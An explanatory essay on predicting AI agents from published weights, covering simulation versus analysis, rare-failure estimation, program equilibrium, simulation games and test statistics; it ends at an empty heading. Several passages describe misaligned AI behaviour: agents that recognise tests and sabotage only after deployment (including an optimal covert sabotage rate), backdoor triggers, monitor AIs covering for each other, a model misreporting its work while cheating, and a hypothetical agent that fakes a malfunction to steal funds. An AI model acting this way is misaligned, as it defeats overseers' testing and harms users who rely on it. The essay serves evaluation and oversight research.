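# Predicting an AI agent from its weights: running the model versus understanding it

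## Two ways to predict an agent whose weights are public

An AI agent is a software system that uses a neural network, now usually a large language model, to choose actions such as sending a message, calling a tool or accepting an offer. The network's computations depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Some developers keep their weights private and let outsiders use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish them, so anyone with enough hardware can run the same network themselves.

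People and other agents who are about to deal with an agent whose weights are public can try to predict this counterpart's behaviour in two ways. They can simulate it by running the weights on an input and observing the output. Or they can analyse the weights to work out what the network will do, perhaps without running it at all. Simulation is easy, but it supports narrower conclusions than it seems to. Analysis could in principle support much broader conclusions, but for large models it is still mostly a research programme.

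### What one run computes

A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula, arranged in layers of nodes. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes out what a single node does. In simplified notation:

y = σ(c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the values from the previous layer, the c's and b are weights, and σ is a simple fixed function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the c's are 3 and −4 and b is 1, inputs of 2 and 1 give 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. With the inputs swapped, the sum is 3 − 8 + 1 = −4, which ReLU turns into 0. One run of the network repeats this step for every node, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. Each step is easy to follow, but a large model has billions of weights.

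In a language model the input is a text, cut into words or pieces of words that the field calls tokens, and the output is a score for every token that could come next. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service agent with only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. The scores come out as 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula, softmax, turns scores z into probabilities:

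pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here that gives 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks a token. A greedy decoder always picks the most likely one, so this agent would look up the order every time. A sampling decoder picks at random in proportion to these probabilities, so the agent would deny the request about one time in fifty. The chosen token is added to the text, and the network runs again to score candidates for the next one.

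### Running the weights or reading them

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and observe its outputs. It defines white-box access as access to everything inside the model, including the intermediate values of each run, along with the ability to train the model further. The same terms also describe methods, so someone who has the weights can still use a black-box method by running inputs and recording outputs. This is reasonable because, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) observes, these networks are so complicated that their internal information is hard to use.

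The two methods use different kinds of reasoning. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the white-box method, gives an example. A network reads n bits and outputs a number, and a rough argument from its structure suggests that the outputs average 0. Suppose we then run the network on a hundred random inputs, and every output is 1. The black-box conclusion is that the average is about 1, because a hundred random inputs should be representative. ARC's kind of estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20. It counts the hundred outputs it has checked, but keeps its estimated average of 0 for the other inputs until something in the weights explains why they should also give 1.

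For most networks the black-box answer would be much better, and ARC expects that a short explanation exists whenever a network really does always output 1. The reason for the rule is that training has shaped the weights to look good to the people who test them and, as ARC says in a later essay, quite possibly to fool them. Good behaviour on the inputs they tried is therefore weak evidence about the rest. A mechanistic estimate is a prediction that follows the rule, deducing behaviour from structure and never assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones.

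*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation procedure, provided the analyst also knows how training arrived at the weights. If so, an analyst could estimate how often one chess network would beat another without having them play. The need to know about training is a serious obstacle for anyone who has only the published weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs of equal length give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. ARC concedes that, in the worst case, standard white-box analysis would be hopeless against weights scrambled this way.

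### Three questions about a counterpart

Suppose that a company's buying agent is about to bargain with a seller's agent, and that the seller's agent runs on a public model. The buyer would like to know whether the counterpart will reveal the lowest price it may accept. That could mean any of three things:

- Will it reveal the price in reply to this exact message?
- How often will it reveal the price, over the messages that buyers actually send?
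- Is there any message at all that makes it reveal the price?

Running the model once is enough to predict how the counterpart will respond to a specific message, without any theory of how the network works, as long as the run reproduces everything the counterpart will receive. The prediction applies only to that exact message, so even changing the greeting makes it a different input.

For the how-often question, one run is nearly worthless. If the true rate is 30%, a single run will show no leak 70% of the time. The question also needs an ingredient that the weights do not contain, namely an input distribution: the probabilities with which the counterpart will meet each possible input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the target as

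Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

where D is the input distribution, M is the model, and C is a test that returns 1 when the output has the property in question. The obvious way to estimate this is Monte Carlo sampling: draw many inputs from D, run them all and count. It works well for common behaviour (how sure the count makes one is a matter for the later section on test runs). It fails for rare behaviour. Wu and Hilton point out that when the probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n runs almost always contains no cases, so the count cannot tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

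Rare behaviors can still matter. If the counterpart leaks its price once in a million conversations, a tester who runs a thousand has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a leak. Over ten million real conversations, at least one leak is almost certain. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) raises this concern about models in mass use. Wu and Hilton's main concern is that the input distribution may shift, so that inputs that were rare in testing become common later, especially if someone deliberately looks for them.

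A single run can answer the any-input question with a yes if the tester happens to find a message that works, but no practical number of runs can establish a no. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token sequences. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a checker that only queries the model must, in the worst case, try on the order of all of them.

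Having the weights helps here, but only to a limited extent. Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Looking for a backdoor (a trigger, planted through the training data, that switches on hidden behaviour) appears to be harder still. Wurm proves that when the trigger comes from a fixed finite alphabet, the problem is one level higher in the standard ranking of problems by difficulty. Worst cases are not typical, and formal checkers do succeed on small networks, but going beyond a few million neurons remains a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

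### Games between programs that can read each other

Long before anyone published a language model, game theorists studied agents whose internals others can read. Their standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
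| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own.

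In a program game, players submit computer programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The idea goes back to the 1980s, but Tennenholtz named its solution in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player gains by replacing only their own. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's description of the computer, in which a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He used the second role to build a very short program, which later authors call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

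When both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts don't match, so the other player's program defects and the deviator earns at most 1. Neither player gains by deviating, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, even in a game played only once with no reputation at stake and no contract. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium too.

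Tennenholtz's general theorem shows that players using programs of this type can sustain any outcome they could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each gets at least what they could secure if everyone else tried to minimize their payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this minimum is 1. One program could therefore cooperate only 60% of the time while the other always cooperates, for average payoffs of 3.8 and 1.8. The player who gets 1.8 can't do better by changing their program, because any change makes the other program always defect, which leaves them with at most 1.

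The weakness is in the word "identical". Suppose that two programmers have the same idea and write it down separately:

```
if other == me: cooperate, else: defect
if other ==  me: cooperate, else: defect
```

The second line has one extra space, so the texts differ, both programs defect, and two players who meant to cooperate get 1 each. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), adds that swapping the two branches ("if different, defect, else cooperate") has the same effect. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but this is mostly impossible for those who write their programs at different times, for more complicated tasks. The problem is worse for neural networks, because rounding the weights to save memory changes nearly every number in the file and may hardly change what the network does.

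The natural fix is to predict what the other program will do and ignore how it is written. Filan points out that, strictly speaking, the two CliqueBots above do behave differently, because each cooperates with a different text, so a rule that treats programs the same when they act alike needs a careful definition of "acting alike". Oesterheld agrees that nobody has fully formalised the robustness people want. Still, predicting behaviour removes the sensitivity to spaces and semicolons. The two main ways for a program to do this are to run the other program or to search for a proof about it. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) favour running the other program when it is a large neural network, since it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it.

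How literally this applies to AI agents is debatable. Duclaux and colleagues say that model weights can serve as a program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs and read their opponents' programs. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and some were deceptive. Cooperation between agents is also not always desirable. If one AI system is meant to check another, mutual cooperation can mean that they cover for each other. In the experiments of Duclaux and colleagues, letting programs see more of one another led to more mutual cooperation.

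### What the weights leave open

Published weights are only part of an agent, whereas the text submitted in a program game is the whole agent. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's state as the user's goal, the conversation so far, its memory and retrieved documents, the tools available to it, and its surroundings, such as files, databases and the clock. The same weights can produce a different action when any of these changes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes companies that deploy somebody else's model and so hold the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the document stores and the tool records, but not the weights. A party that predicts a counterpart from public weights has the weights but not the rest.

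An agent's action can also depend on chance. A sampling decoder draws random numbers from a seeded generator, and a different seed can lead to a different action. A run is repeatable if the seed, weights, context, decoder and numerical environment are all fixed. The numerical environment can matter even when the decoder uses no random numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt through the open model Qwen3-235B, with greedy decoding, produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for 102 tokens. At the next one, 992 runs placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens" and 8 in "New York City". Computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly changes a sum, and the server's order depended on how many requests it was handling at once. Once Thinking Machines made the calculation independent of that number, all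 1,000 texts were identical. A predictor with the right weights and prompt can therefore still predict the wrong token when two are nearly tied.

The prompt is usually the bigger gap. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) cites two studies from the same year on the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues found that language models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas when the description contains no loaded wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a mechanism inside a network that suppresses defection, the equilibrium choice, when the game is called the "prisoner's dilemma" and switches off under neutral labels. Someone who simulates such an agent on a bare table of payoffs could therefore predict defection, but the agent could cooperate in a game whose prompt says "prisoner's dilemma".

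## Deciding whether a simulation is worth its cost

To simulate an agent faithfully, someone has to obtain its weights, rebuild the prompt and tools around them, run the agent and read the output. Whether this is worth doing depends on what the result could change, and on the counterpart's owner, who may behave differently because others can check. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models the problem as a game. It starts from any ordinary two-player game and gives one player, the simulator, the extra option to pay a cost c, learn which action the other player will take, and then choose the best reply to it. The simulated player gets no new options and does not find out whether the simulator has paid.

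### Alice and the investment assistant

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI agent to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, it fakes a malfunction and siphons off all $150,000. Alice can also walk out. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
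|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate, then choose** | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

Without the bottom row of the game, Alice can expect to earn 25(1 − d) − 100d, or 25 − 125d, from trusting an AI that defects with probability d. This is negative once d exceeds 20%. If Alice trusted the AI, Bobble would do best by having it defect every time, so in every equilibrium Alice walks out and both sides get nothing.

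Now Bobble shares enough of the AI's code that Alice can pay a programmer 7 to run it in a sandbox and see what it will do. The outcome in which Alice always simulates and the AI always cooperates, with payoffs of 18 and 25, is not stable. Alice could save 7 by skipping the simulation, and if she did, Bobble would gain by switching to defection. Both sides therefore have to randomise, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options.

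Take Bobble's options first. Cooperating earns 25 whether or not Alice simulates. Defecting earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If t is the probability that she trusts blindly, Bobble is indifferent when

150t = 25, so t = 1/6

and Alice simulates the other 5/6 of the time. Alice, in turn, is indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating when

25 − 125d = 25(1 − d) − c, so d = c/100

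With c = 7, the AI defects 7% of the time. Alice earns 16.25 whether she trusts blindly (25 − 125 × 0.07) or simulates (0.93 × 25 − 7). Bobble gets 25. Alice loses her savings only when the AI defects and she has not simulated it, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

The old outcome is still possible, though. If Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, a simulation is too unlikely to show cooperation to be worth running. She walks out without running one, and Bobble then has no reason to change anything. Simulation makes a cooperative equilibrium possible but does not guarantee that the players will reach it.

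### What a simulation is worth

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information of simulation as the simulator's average payoff when choosing after learning the other player's action, minus the best average payoff available when choosing blind:

VoI = Σ_b P(b) · max_a u(a, b) − max_a Σ_b P(b) · u(a, b)

Here b runs over the counterpart's actions, P(b) is the probability of b, a runs over the simulator's actions, and u is the simulator's payoff before subtracting c.

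For Alice, the first term is 25(1 − d), because she trusts the AI when it is going to cooperate and walks out when it isn't. The second term depends on what she would do without simulating. When d is below 20%, she would trust the AI, so simulating is worth 100d, because each defection she catches saves her 100. When d is above 20%, she would walk out, so simulating is worth 25(1 − d), because it finds cooperative AIs that she would otherwise have turned away. The value peaks at 20, when d = 20%. If c exceeds 20, Alice therefore never simulates, and everyone again gets nothing. Her equilibrium payoff, 25 − 1.25c, also reaches zero at c = 20.

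This calculation is useful even to someone who doubts that the counterpart's owner is playing an equilibrium, because it requires only a belief about d, the chance of defection. If a simulation costs 7, Alice should run it when she thinks d is between 7% and 72%. At 2% the simulation is worth only 2 to her, and at 95% only 1.25, because she can already be fairly sure of the result and it is unlikely to change what she does.

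In an equilibrium where Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes doesn't, the value of information must equal c. If it were higher, simulating would be her best option and she would always do it. If it were lower, she would never do it. With d at 7%, the informed payoff is 23.25 and the blind payoff is 16.25. The difference is 7, which equals c, so the AI is just unreliable enough that simulating leaves Alice no worse off.

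### Why cheaper simulation need not mean more simulation

One would expect Alice to simulate more often as simulation gets cheaper. But the equation that fixed her behaviour, 150t = 25, does not contain c. It contains only Bobble's payoffs, because the job of her randomising is to keep Bobble indifferent. What changes with the cost is how often the AI defects:

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | AI defects | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
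|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 14 | 5/6 | 14% | 7.5 | 25 |
| above 20 | never | at least 20% | 0 | 0 |

How often Alice checks depends only on Bobble's temptation to steal. If a theft brought in 50 instead of 150, she would need to check only half the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any game, there is a finite list of costs at which the equilibria can change abruptly. Between two neighbouring costs on the list, each equilibrium can be followed as c changes, with the simulator's probabilities staying fixed and the simulated player's probabilities changing linearly. The simulated player's payoff also stays constant. Bobble therefore has a strong reason to lower the cost of checking its AI below 20, perhaps by publishing more of the code, but no reason to lower it from 19 to 1, because all the benefit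 would go to Alice.

Real players may not behave as the theorem predicts. *Trust or Check?* (2026) simulated a repeated game in which 100 users and 100 AI creators learned by trial and error, and users could pay to monitor creators. When monitoring was free, the creators learned to cooperate. As it got more expensive, more users learned to trust without checking, and cooperation fell. This does not contradict the theorem, because Alice makes a single decision and is not learning over a repeated game, but it suggests that people who adjust their habits from experience will check less when checking costs more.

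### Who gains and who loses

Alice's game is a generalised trust game, in which the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the agent that can be simulated. Kovařík and colleagues define these as games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could publicly commit to one action before the other player moved. They prove that in all such games, except some with ties in the payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if its cost is low enough.

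When the players' interests are directly opposed, simulation can only help the simulator. In one example, the counterpart picks a whole number between 1 and N, and the simulator tries to guess it. The simulator wins 1 from the counterpart if the guess is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. With N = 10, a simulator that guesses blindly loses 0.8 per round on average, while one that can run the simulation for free wins 1 every round. The counterpart's owner would therefore want simulation to be as expensive as possible.

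It is stranger that the ability to simulate can hurt the simulator. In the following game the simulator chooses the row, and the simulator's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so the row player plays Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If the row player is known to always simulate, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and play Up. The column player then gets 2 and the row player gets 1, because simulation has given the column player the advantage of moving first. A seller could gain the same advantage over buyers who read its agent by deploying one that never lowers its price. When simulation is free, this equilibrium, which is worse for the row player, exists alongside the original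 one. If somebody pays the row player to simulate, the original equilibrium disappears.

Simulation can also harm both players when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose one player proposes a joint project that will earn each of them 100, and the partner will keep the profits behind a four-letter password. Without simulation, the proposer would have to guess among 456,976 passwords and would go to jail for a wrong guess, so they leave the account alone and the project goes ahead. If the proposer can easily simulate the partner's choice of password, stealing becomes easy. The partner foresees this and refuses the project, so both get nothing.

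In some games, both players prefer simulation to have a moderate cost. Kovařík and colleagues describe one in which Bob chooses between the joint project and a guessing game heavily biased in his favour. Alice would gain 100 from knowing his password and 300 from knowing his number in the guessing game. If a simulation costs 101, she therefore has no reason to run one just to steal the password, but she can still benefit from running one to protect herself against the guessing game. In equilibrium, Alice simulates a quarter of the time, Bob almost always chooses the joint project, and they earn about 100 and 75. If simulation were free, or so expensive that Alice never used it, they would both earn nothing.

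Deciding whether simulation can make both players of an arbitrary game better off is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But if the game's payoffs contain no special coincidences and simulation takes few resources, a program can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. Someone who can write down the payoffs of such a game can then work out the effect of simulation before offering it.

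### When the simulation shows the odds but not the draw

Everything so far assumes that a simulation reveals the action the counterpart will take. This assumption fails for a language model that samples its output using a private random seed, because someone with its weights and prompt can work out how likely each action is but not which one it will take. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Alice can pay to learn the mixed strategy of Bob's robot, which is the probability it assigns to each action, but not which action it will draw.

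In rock-paper-scissors, if Bob sends a robot that picks each move with probability 1/3, Alice learns nothing useful by simulating it. If Bob instead chooses at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, Alice learns exactly which move is coming, because the randomness is in Bob's choice of robot rather than in the robot itself.

This is enough to destroy the gains in the plain trust game. The follow-up uses slightly different numbers: cooperation earns each side 20, defection costs Alice 100 and earns Bob 100, and a simulation costs 2. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because an Alice who simulates it will still trust it. The same reasoning leads him to keep lowering the rate to about 83%, where Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot. He can ignore what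 she paid for the simulation, because she has already spent it by the time she decides whether to trust. Since no robot that Bob would send leaves her enough profit to cover the simulation, she doesn't simulate, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

The argument depends on Alice accepting any deal even slightly better than nothing. If she could commit to rejecting every robot that cooperates less than 99% of the time, Bob would have to send a better one. Both papers rule this out by assuming that the simulator always makes the best reply to what the simulation shows. The 2023 paper acknowledges that this assumption limits how widely its results apply.

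Morgan and Vardy (2013) had already found a similar result in many standard games, including models of competing firms. If the second mover has to pay even a small cost to see the first move, moving first loses its strategic value, and the payoffs are the same as if the move were invisible. In their analysis, the value returns when the players are less than fully rational, which gives some reason to think that the trust game's collapse is also less complete in practice.

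The negative result extends beyond trust games. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds creates no equilibrium that is better for both players in any game where the robot sees the simulator's move before it acts, as long as no other reply to that move would make both players better off. Such a robot can respond harshly to every move except the one Bob wants and give Alice no more for that move than she could have guaranteed herself anyway, so she has no reason to simulate.

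Some gains survive if Alice can also trust Bob partially, for instance by registering the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, and his robot can't tell partial from full trust. Partial trust earns each side 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. Bob now has to stop lowering the robot's cooperation rate at about 88%, because below that Alice would switch from full to partial trust, and he would lose more from that than he would gain from the extra defections. In equilibrium, with a simulation cost of 2, Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. She earns about 3.4 and he earns about 17.2, whereas both would earn nothing if she could not simulate.

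Simulation can still help when the players have to agree on a project as well as trust each other. In the games that Kovařík and colleagues study, both players opt out without simulation. If simulation takes few enough resources and Alice and Bob favour different projects, there is an equilibrium in which Bob mostly goes along with Alice's favourite because she sometimes simulates him.

Hidden randomness helps when cooperation depends on a secret. If Bob's robot draws its password at random, a simulation reveals only that every password is equally likely, and the joint project can go ahead. In some games, both players gain from a simulation that shows the probability of each random outcome but would not gain from one that showed the outcome itself.

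### How far the assumptions hold

Alice's programmer has to run the same agent that will later handle her money. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party could supply fake code or change it after sharing it. Public weights give some protection against fakes, but they aren't enough, because in the trust game Bobble instructs the AI to cooperate or defect. With a language model, that instruction could be in a private system prompt that Alice never sees.

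Accuracy matters too. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in how the second player observes the first player's move can eliminate the advantage of moving first. In the trust game, Bobble profits from cooperating only because Alice can see that the AI will cooperate. A simulation that is right 99% of the time may therefore provide less than 99% of the benefit.

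The weakest assumption is that the agent cannot tell a simulation from the real thing, or at least cannot act on the difference. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show what happens when this assumption fails in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. A company runs a coding agent on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no sabotage, uses the agent on 10,000 real tasks. The company starts with even odds that the agent is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write insecure code once deployed. If a misaligned agent sabotaged 1% of tasks in both testing and deployment, passing all the tests would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But an agent that recognises every test can behave perfectly in all 1,000 and then sabotage all 10,000 real tasks, so passing the tests is no evidence of what it will do once deployed.

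If the agent can't distinguish tests from real use at all, it has to choose a single sabotage rate p for both. An agent that gains 1 from each act of sabotage and nothing from honest work will maximise

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

which is the chance of passing every test times the expected number of sabotaged tasks afterwards. The best choice is p = 1/1001. The agent then has a 37% chance of getting through, and if it does, it sabotages about 10 of the 10,000 tasks. So the tests catch most misaligned agents and also restrain the ones they miss. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call these two effects screening and disciplining. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) extends this kind of model to agents that face several sorts of test, such as a self-driving car tried in the city, on the highway and off-road.

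Suppose an agent can only sometimes tell whether it is being tested, because most inputs contain no clue but a few make it certain. If real use often includes such revealing inputs, an agent that sees none can infer that it is probably in a test. It may then do best to behave well until it sees proof that it is deployed, and running more tests will not catch it. If the revealing inputs are instead common in tests, an ordinary-looking input suggests real use, so the agent may misbehave during a test, and more tests can catch it. The value of more simulations therefore depends partly on what the agent could see in real use that it would never see in a test. Language models do sometimes notice that they are being tested, as the next section describes.

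Even an agent that believes the simulation is real can pass the test if the tester doesn't recognise the harm it does. For example, Alice could watch a simulated AI move her money into a fund without realising that Bobble owns the fund. Kovařík and colleagues model this kind of unrecognised harm as a third action, which serves the agent's own goals with no risk of detection. In their model, a misaligned agent never chooses honest work over this action.

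Finally, only Alice can simulate. If she deploys an agent of her own and Bobble can predict when it will run a check, her equilibrium strategy would lose her about 1.7 on average, because Bobble's AI would cooperate in the 5/6 of cases where she is going to check and steal in the other 1/6. She would do better to simulate visibly every time instead of randomising. Bobble would then always cooperate, and she would earn 18, more than the 16.25 she gets when her choice is secret. This works as long as Bobble predicts only whether she will check. If each side's agent decides what to do by simulating the other's, each simulation has to wait for the other to finish, so the programs need some way to stop.

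## Running the weights on inputs you expect

Running the weights is simple in principle as long as only one side simulates, though it can take a very large number of runs. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a seller's agent will agree to one price and then send an invoice for more. The buyer's developers can test the seller's model in advance by running it on thousands of typical orders and counting how often it overcharges. Or the buying agent can wait until it has an offer, run the model on the conversation so far plus the acceptance it is about to send, and check the resulting invoice.

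Running the model on the exact input gives the better prediction when possible, because it computes what the buyer wants to know. But the buyer needs everything the counterpart will receive, in time to act on the result. If the counterpart samples its output, ten runs that produce identical invoices can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a 26% chance that the next invoice will differ. When the decision is a single token, such as "accept" or "reject", the buyer can read the token's probability directly instead of repeating the run. A buying agent that tries twenty drafts and picks the one with the best simulated reply should run the chosen draft again with fresh random numbers, because that reply may have been good by chance.

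A test in advance covers a whole range of deals and leaves time to find another seller. It goes like this:

1. Fix the agent: the checkpoint (the exact version of the weights), the system prompt, the tools, the memory and the sampling settings.
2. Draw inputs from the distribution that the counterpart will meet in real use.
3. Write down what counts as a failure and how many runs to do.
4. Run the inputs and count the failures.
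5. Turn the count into an upper bound on the failure rate.

### Setting up the runs

Small errors in the first step can change the answer a lot. Temperature, for example, is a sampling setting that divides every score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal's toy customer-service agent denies the request about one time in 50 at a temperature of 1, but about one time in 1,260 at 0.5 with the same scores. The system prompt is harder to get right because it is usually private. A cautious tester can write several plausible ones, count the failures separately for each, and plan around the worst result.

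If the counterpart works on long tasks, the tester may also have to recreate the middle of one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after an incident in its own testing. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary to save space. The researchers took a summary from just before the moment they wanted to study, edited it, and let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. A second model with no internet access simulated the replies from the agent's tools. The same method would work on a counterpart with public weights if the tester can guess what the summary would contain.

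Someone also has to recognise failures in the output. If the graders miss half of the overcharges, the true bound is twice the calculated one. Failures are easy to miss. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested a model from the AI company Anthropic for cheating. After skimming the few runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the model's code, and that the difference mattered.

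### What a clean record proves

Suppose the tester runs 10,000 orders and finds no overcharge. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean record in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any p that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely, so the largest p that survives solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

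p ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300 overcharges in a million deals. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million clean runs.

The cost depends on how long each run is. As an illustration, suppose that a million tokens cost $1, that a short exchange takes 5,000 tokens, and that a long task with many tool calls takes 500,000:

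| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Failures it allows in a million deals | Cost, short exchanges | Cost, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | $0.50 | $50 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | $50 | $5,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $15,000 | $1.5 million |

Making the bound ten times tighter costs ten times as much. Almost anyone with a serious deal at stake can afford the middle row. The bottom row makes sense only for someone who expects a huge number of deals or a very expensive failure, by the same reasoning Alice used to decide when to pay for a simulation. Better estimators for rare failures, covered later, are meant to avoid this cost.

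If the tester does see failures, the bound rises to about 4.7/n for one and 6.3/n for two. For common behaviour, the usual margin of error is more useful:

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

An agent that overcharges in 300 of 1,000 runs therefore has a true rate of roughly 27% to 33%.

Three things can make the bound look better than it is:

- **Luck.** A 95% bound still fails some of the time. If a buyer tests a hundred agents that all overcharge 3 times in 10,000, about five of them will pass with a clean record.
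- **Restarting.** If the tester starts a new count whenever a failure spoils the old one, an agent that deserves to fail gets as many attempts as it needs. This is why the number of runs belongs in the plan.
- **Repeated inputs.** Running 100 different orders 100 times each also makes 10,000 runs. But if each order either always or never leads to an overcharge, the tester has checked only 100 cases, and the bound is 3%.

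### Same weights, same input, different output

Thinking Machines made its greedy outputs repeatable by changing the calculation on its own server. A predictor has a harder task, because the counterpart's owner may use different hardware and has no reason to copy the predictor's settings.

The trouble comes from rounding. Many models run in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits and keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 should give 257, but BF16 rounds that back to 256, and the same happens if you add another 1. Adding the two 1s together first, then adding the result to 256, gives 258. Different chips, or different numbers of chips, split long sums in different ways, so they make different rounding errors.

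*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect under greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). In FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, the results were almost perfectly reproducible. They varied moderately in FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits than BF16. In BF16, even the share of correct answers varied substantially.

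Switching to FP32 makes the tester's own runs repeatable, but it doesn't make them match a counterpart that runs in BF16. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that greedy outputs diverge when the same model runs at different precisions. Its proposed correction reduces the divergence but does not guarantee identical outputs, and it adds less than 4% to the running time for small batches on one type of GPU. It is safest to run the model in the format the counterpart probably uses and to treat the result as likely instead of certain.

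One changed token can spoil a prediction. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a slight change in the scores makes a greedy decoder choose "butter" instead of "eggs", and everything after that word may then differ. To find these weak points, a tester can run the same input on two hardware set-ups, or check how close the two most likely tokens are at each step. A near tie at an important token, such as one that sets a price, is a warning that the prediction could fail. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) takes the second approach and measures how much token probabilities vary, which gives more detail than comparing finished texts.

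### Getting it right once

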